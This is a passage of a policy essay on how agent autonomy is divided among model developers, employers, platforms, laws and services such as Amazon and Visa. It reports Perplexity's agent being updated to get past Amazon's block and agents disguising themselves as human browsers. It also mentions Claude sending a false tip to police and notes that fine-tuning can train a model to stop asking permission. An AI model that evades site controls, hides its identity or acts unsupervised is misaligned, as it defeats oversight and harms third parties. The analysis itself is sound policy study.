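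Both studies cover one provider's models and rely on Claude's reading of the transcripts. Outside research gives them some support. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, and a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. Neither contradicts the idea of an overhang, since a business may supervise an agent closely because it has good reasons for caution or because it hasn't yet tried supervising it less.

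Anthropic argues from its results that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It wants rules to focus on whether somebody can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that ask for approval less often. But there is fairly good evidence that approvals become a formality, and Amazon, which sells a different remedy, also worries about tired approvers.

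### How an employer approves an agent

A company first decides whether to approve an agent for use, and then which of the agent's actions need approval. In an unusually detailed account of the first decision at ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues describe a review process that had run for two years, with an intake procedure, risk questionnaires, trained advisers and a dashboard that tracks every AI project. The process worked well for older kinds of AI system, but it was not enough for agents, because the company also had to decide how much each one could do by itself.

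After rating an agent's capability, the reviewers look for a permitted level of autonomy at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the project goes back for redesign. The table applies the company's five levels to the shop.

| Level | The person's part | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "hands on" | Does the work and calls on the agent for single tasks | Clerk asks the agent to find an order |
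| 2, "instructions on" | Decides, with the agent's advice | Agent recommends a refund; clerk pays it |
| 3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Agent pays once the clerk approves |
| 4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits beforehand | Agent pays anything under $50 by itself |
| 5, "mind off" | Sets policy | Agent runs the whole refund service within a policy the shop has written |

At the third level an agent may also act without approval if people can reverse the action or limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves changes to a shared code store, where a programmer can restore the earlier version. This exception does not apply to an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. From the fourth level up, nobody checks individual steps, so most failures come from badly chosen goals and limits. The company's own staff set those limits, and a model developer would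 have no way to know that they had set them badly.

The framework also keeps the two ratings separate over time. If the shop switched to a stronger model, the capability rating might rise from three to four, but the agent would keep its old permissions until somebody reviewed them. A less capable agent may have more freedom than a stronger one if its job is narrow enough.

A small customer, such as a shop with six employees, will probably accept whatever its platform offers, so the platform's default is likely to be the only approval decision anybody makes. Copilot Studio's default lets agents use new tools without asking for approval. This matters more for the shop than for ExxonMobil, which has trained risk advisers.

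### Choosing within what the model allows

One objection is that administrators, supervisors and clerks can choose only among options the model makes possible, so the developer who built the model has made the decision that matters.

Suppose a model can do a job reliably for 12 hours unattended, but the platform closes the machine after eight, the administrator allows four, and the supervisor checks every hour. The agent works alone for one hour, because the lowest limit applies. With a new model that could work for 24 hours, it would still work alone for one. The developer's limit matters only when it is lower than all the others, and if Anthropic is right about the overhang, that is not the case for most agents.

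The objection is stronger for the hardest work, where the model's ability often limits an agent more than its permissions do. An administrator who permits an agent to run a month-long research project gains nothing if no available model can finish one. In those cases the developer decides what is possible, at least until a rival's model or an open-weight one catches up.

The model's training also matters when the people downstream are careless. If the supervisor never checks, the administrator has set no rules and the platform doesn't ask for approval by default, the model's own behaviour is the only limit left. Limited capability is no protection in that case, since a weak model can still pay refunds. A trained inclination to stop and ask could help, because the model keeps it on every platform that offers the model. But when an incoming email starts the agent, its question may go to the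 customer who wants the money.

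## How law, and the services agents act on, divide the decision

If the supervisor, the administrator and the platform all leave an agent unsupervised, a law could still require one of them to put a person in charge of it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this, although its rules on human oversight don't apply yet.

### Developers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The Act gives different duties to companies in three roles. The provider of a general-purpose model trains a model such as GPT or Claude and puts it on the market. The provider of an AI system turns a model into a product and sells or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its work. Anthropic is a model provider when it sells access to Claude and a system provider when it sells Claude Code. A shop that uses a refund agent is a deployer, and it is also a system provider if it built the agent itself.

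Model providers must document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risk", report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission's code of practice, which providers can follow to comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. But no rule requires a model provider to limit how freely its customers' agents act.

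The Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or run critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. If a bank buys an agent that assesses people's loan applications, the agent's maker has to build in a way to stop it, and the bank has to assign trained staff who have the authority to do so.

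Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. Oversight must suit the system's "risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent at Feng's fifth level, where the user only observes, might comply if the observer could stop it in time. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, and usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

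A refund agent isn't on the high-risk list. If it chats with customers, its maker must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, and the Act requires little else.

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Suppose a recruitment agency connects a general assistant to its applicants' files and lets it reject people. The agency then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 14's design requirements itself. The assistant's original maker must normally supply information and technical help, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in its usage policy can be enough to do that, whether or not anyone enforces it.

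Changing the model itself rarely has the same effect. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%. A company could stay far below the threshold while training an open-weight model to stop asking for permission.

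The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October, gives the dates now in force.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with AI |
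| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, including human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems built into regulated products |

The delay came partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time. For another year, then, model developers in Europe have duties under the Act that have little to do with autonomy, while the duties that would put a person in charge of an agent do not yet apply.

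An older European law goes further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human review. This limits autonomy, and it mostly applies to the deployer. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended it up the supply chain, ruling that a German credit agency makes such a decision itself when it produces a score on which a lender heavily relies. By the same reasoning, the rule might apply to a company that sells an agent's verdicts on loan applicants, even if the bank makes the final decision.

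### American laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for those reports. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

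None of these laws limits how autonomously an agent may act. SB 53 does treat autonomy as a danger that developers have to assess. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack or commits what would be a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But a single incident has to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An unsupervised agent that emptied one company's bank account would fall far short of that threshold. Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because nobody was hurt.

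SB 53 could still restrain autonomy indirectly, because it requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If Anthropic's framework promised that a person would supervise any model doing AI research, California could fine the company for breaking that promise. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 18 hours.

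These laws suit the dangers for which premise 1 holds, meaning those where an agent needs a frontier model to do much harm. They apply to a handful of companies that a state can find and question, and reports and audits would give outsiders evidence that only the developers now have. They do not apply to the shop, its platform or the person who built OpenClaw.

### Rules written for agents

In its framework, Singapore's IMDA advises deployers to limit an agent's tools and access before it starts work, choose the points at which a person must approve, test the whole system, and teach users what it can do. Model developers, platforms and application builders each have a part, but the organisation that deploys the agent remains answerable for what it does. Unlike the American laws, the framework centres on autonomy, and it leaves the decision to the party that knows the task. But it is voluntary,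 so the careless deployers who most need it can ignore it.

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023, before most current agents existed. They place responsibility on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an API, and they exempt organisations that use the technology only internally. A Chinese company that offered customers an agent would probably be responsible for the agent's output even if another company had trained the model. The reported ban on agents on office computers instead restricts where an agent may run.

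### Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's agent

An agent that shops, books or pays does so on websites whose operators may not want it there. Amazon sells businesses tools for building agents, but it has spent much of the past year trying to keep other companies' agents off its shopping site.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find a product on Amazon and order it from the user's account. By Amazon's account, it warned Perplexity at least five times, starting in November 2024, not to send agents into its shop. Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around the block. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was that Perplexity chose not to have Comet announce when its assistant was active. Such an announcement would have let Amazon refuse the assistant.

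Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' password-protected accounts and destroy the data they had collected. The courts suspended the order before it took effect, while Perplexity appealed (Sheridan, Brooks et al., 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*).

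On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
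3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries them out on the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly that it might make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent.

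The ruling is narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, concluded that companies selling agents should avoid connecting their own servers directly to the websites their agents use. Courts might therefore treat an agent that runs in its maker's data centre differently from one that runs on its owner's laptop.

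After the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, Amazon changed its approach. On 21 September it filed a new version of its complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot reported that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

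Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which shouldn't take orders for a restaurant that doesn't want to take part. According to Jones Day (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both may be right. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the sponsored results, and an undisclosed agent can also place a mistaken order that Amazon has to put right. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if websites turn to contracts instead, people could take on legal risk through ordinary browsing unless they checked every site's rules. Yet Goldman also sees the case for backing a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents.

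### Getting agents to identify themselves

Each request a browser sends to a website includes a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. Amazon's conditions of use require agents to declare themselves in this string, and forbid them to imitate human behaviour or get around tests that check for a human, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. Amazon has separate rules for its sellers' agents, which must identify themselves as automated and stop if Amazon tells them to.

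A program can put any text in that line, so the rule depends on honesty, and Amazon's conduct gives agents little reason to be honest. Amazon may block an agent that identifies itself, while one that passes for an ordinary browser can shop. Agents will probably identify themselves only where doing so brings a benefit, such as faster checkout or permission to act at all.

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed an identifier of this kind. Like a business registration, it would be unique to each agent and traceable to the person or company the agent works for. Agents could go without one for trivial tasks, but a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. Cryptographic signatures make such an identifier hard to forge. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. Cloudflare, which handles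 traffic for many websites, has promoted a scheme of this kind called Web Bot Auth.

Payment companies have gone further, because they already decide which transactions to allow. Visa announced in April 2025 that agents could pay with a digital stand-in for the card number, with spending limits set by the cardholder. That October it added a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents by their signed requests.

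A signature on an agent's requests shows who is responsible for the agent, but not whether anyone is supervising it, because an agent that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can sign with the same key. The service therefore has the same difficulty as the model developer in telling whether an agent is supervised.

A service has less need to know whether a person approved an action, however, because it can limit the action either way. A payment company that refuses refunds above $500 blocks a $5,000 refund whether an agent, a careless clerk or a thief requests it. The company can also send its own approval request to the account holder's phone. The answer then doesn't pass through software the agent controls, unless the account holder has also given the agent access to the phone's messages.

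### Reaching agents on any model

Controls at a service work the same way whether an agent runs on Claude, on an open-weight model in a rented data centre, or on a machine under somebody's desk. Amazon can apply its controls to a page request, and a bank to a payment order, without knowing which model chose the action or needing the model developer's cooperation.

Builders can switch to an open-weight model more easily than they can change the account an agent acts on. If the shop moved its refund agent to Kimi, its money would still be in the same bank, under the same limits. A customer who wants an agent to reorder the printer ink they bought on Amazon last year needs Amazon, since no other shop has the order history. In Kraakman's terms, the wrongdoer has no market alternative to that gatekeeper.

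That holds only for agents that need the service's consent. Some failures are serious:

- **Disguise.** A local agent that drives an ordinary browser and types at human speed is hard to tell from a person, and Perplexity needed only a day to get past Amazon's block. Tests that catch more agents also annoy more customers.
- **Break-ins.** A hacking agent looks for a way around the target's controls. Fixing the flaw helps, but a rule that agents must identify themselves doesn't.
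- **Actions with no gatekeeper.** Nobody stands between an agent and the files on its owner's computer. Email providers can filter spam from an agent, but one convincing message to one victim will probably get through.
- **Partial views.** If ten shops each let an agent spend $500 a day, it can spend $5,000 without breaking any shop's limit. A limit on the card would catch this, because every payment goes through the card.
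- **Self-interest.** A shop may refuse a careful agent because it compares prices, and admit a reckless one because it spends freely.

Amazon can employ engineers to detect agents, and says it spent more than $5,000 on tools to keep Comet out, but a small service such as a family hotel would depend on whatever its booking software or payment company provides. A few companies such as Visa and Cloudflare would then make much of the decision. They are about as concentrated as the model developers and no more accountable to the people their rules affect.

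### Who sees, who stops and who pays

The table compares the designs by what each party can do about an agent that acts badly without supervision.

| Design | Who can see the agent | Who can stop it | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage policy | Developer sees requests, rarely approvals | Developer, on closed models only | Mostly the customer, under the developer's terms |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State agencies see frameworks and incident reports; auditors see more in Illinois | Nobody gains a new power over a single agent | Developer pays fines to the state |
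| EU AI Act, once fully in force | Deployer, through logs and trained staff | Deployer's overseer; regulators can order a system off the market | Provider or deployer pays fines, according to whose duty it was |
| Singapore's framework | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, under ordinary law |
| Controls at services | Each service sees what happens there | Each service, for its own accounts | Depends on its terms and on payment law |

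Fines don't compensate anyone, so victims depend on older law, under which they usually seek compensation from the deployer first. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own words. California has since barred a similar defense by statute, so a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

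Developers may have to pay more often in Europe. A 2024 directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim from its maker, or from the maker of a faulty component, without proving negligence. A company that builds a free open-weight model into its product can be liable for the model's defects even if the model's developer isn't. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a person whose agent bought a plane ticket to Japan when asked for cheesecake ingredients. US law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised charges at $50, but somebody who gave an agent the card has probably authorised the purchase, and would depend on the airline for a refund.

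Whoever bears the losses from an agent's mistakes has the strongest reason to supervise it, and for many agents that party also sets the permissions. A shop whose agent gives too many refunds loses its own money, will see the loss in its accounts, and can lower the refund limit the same day. Lawmakers have good reason to leave that limit to the shop. That reason is weaker when mistakes harm people who have no control over the settings, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's agent wrongly turns down or detectives who have to sort through false tips. From December 2027, the EU will require a trained person with the authority to overrule the agent in the loan applicant's case, but the detectives had only a spam filter.
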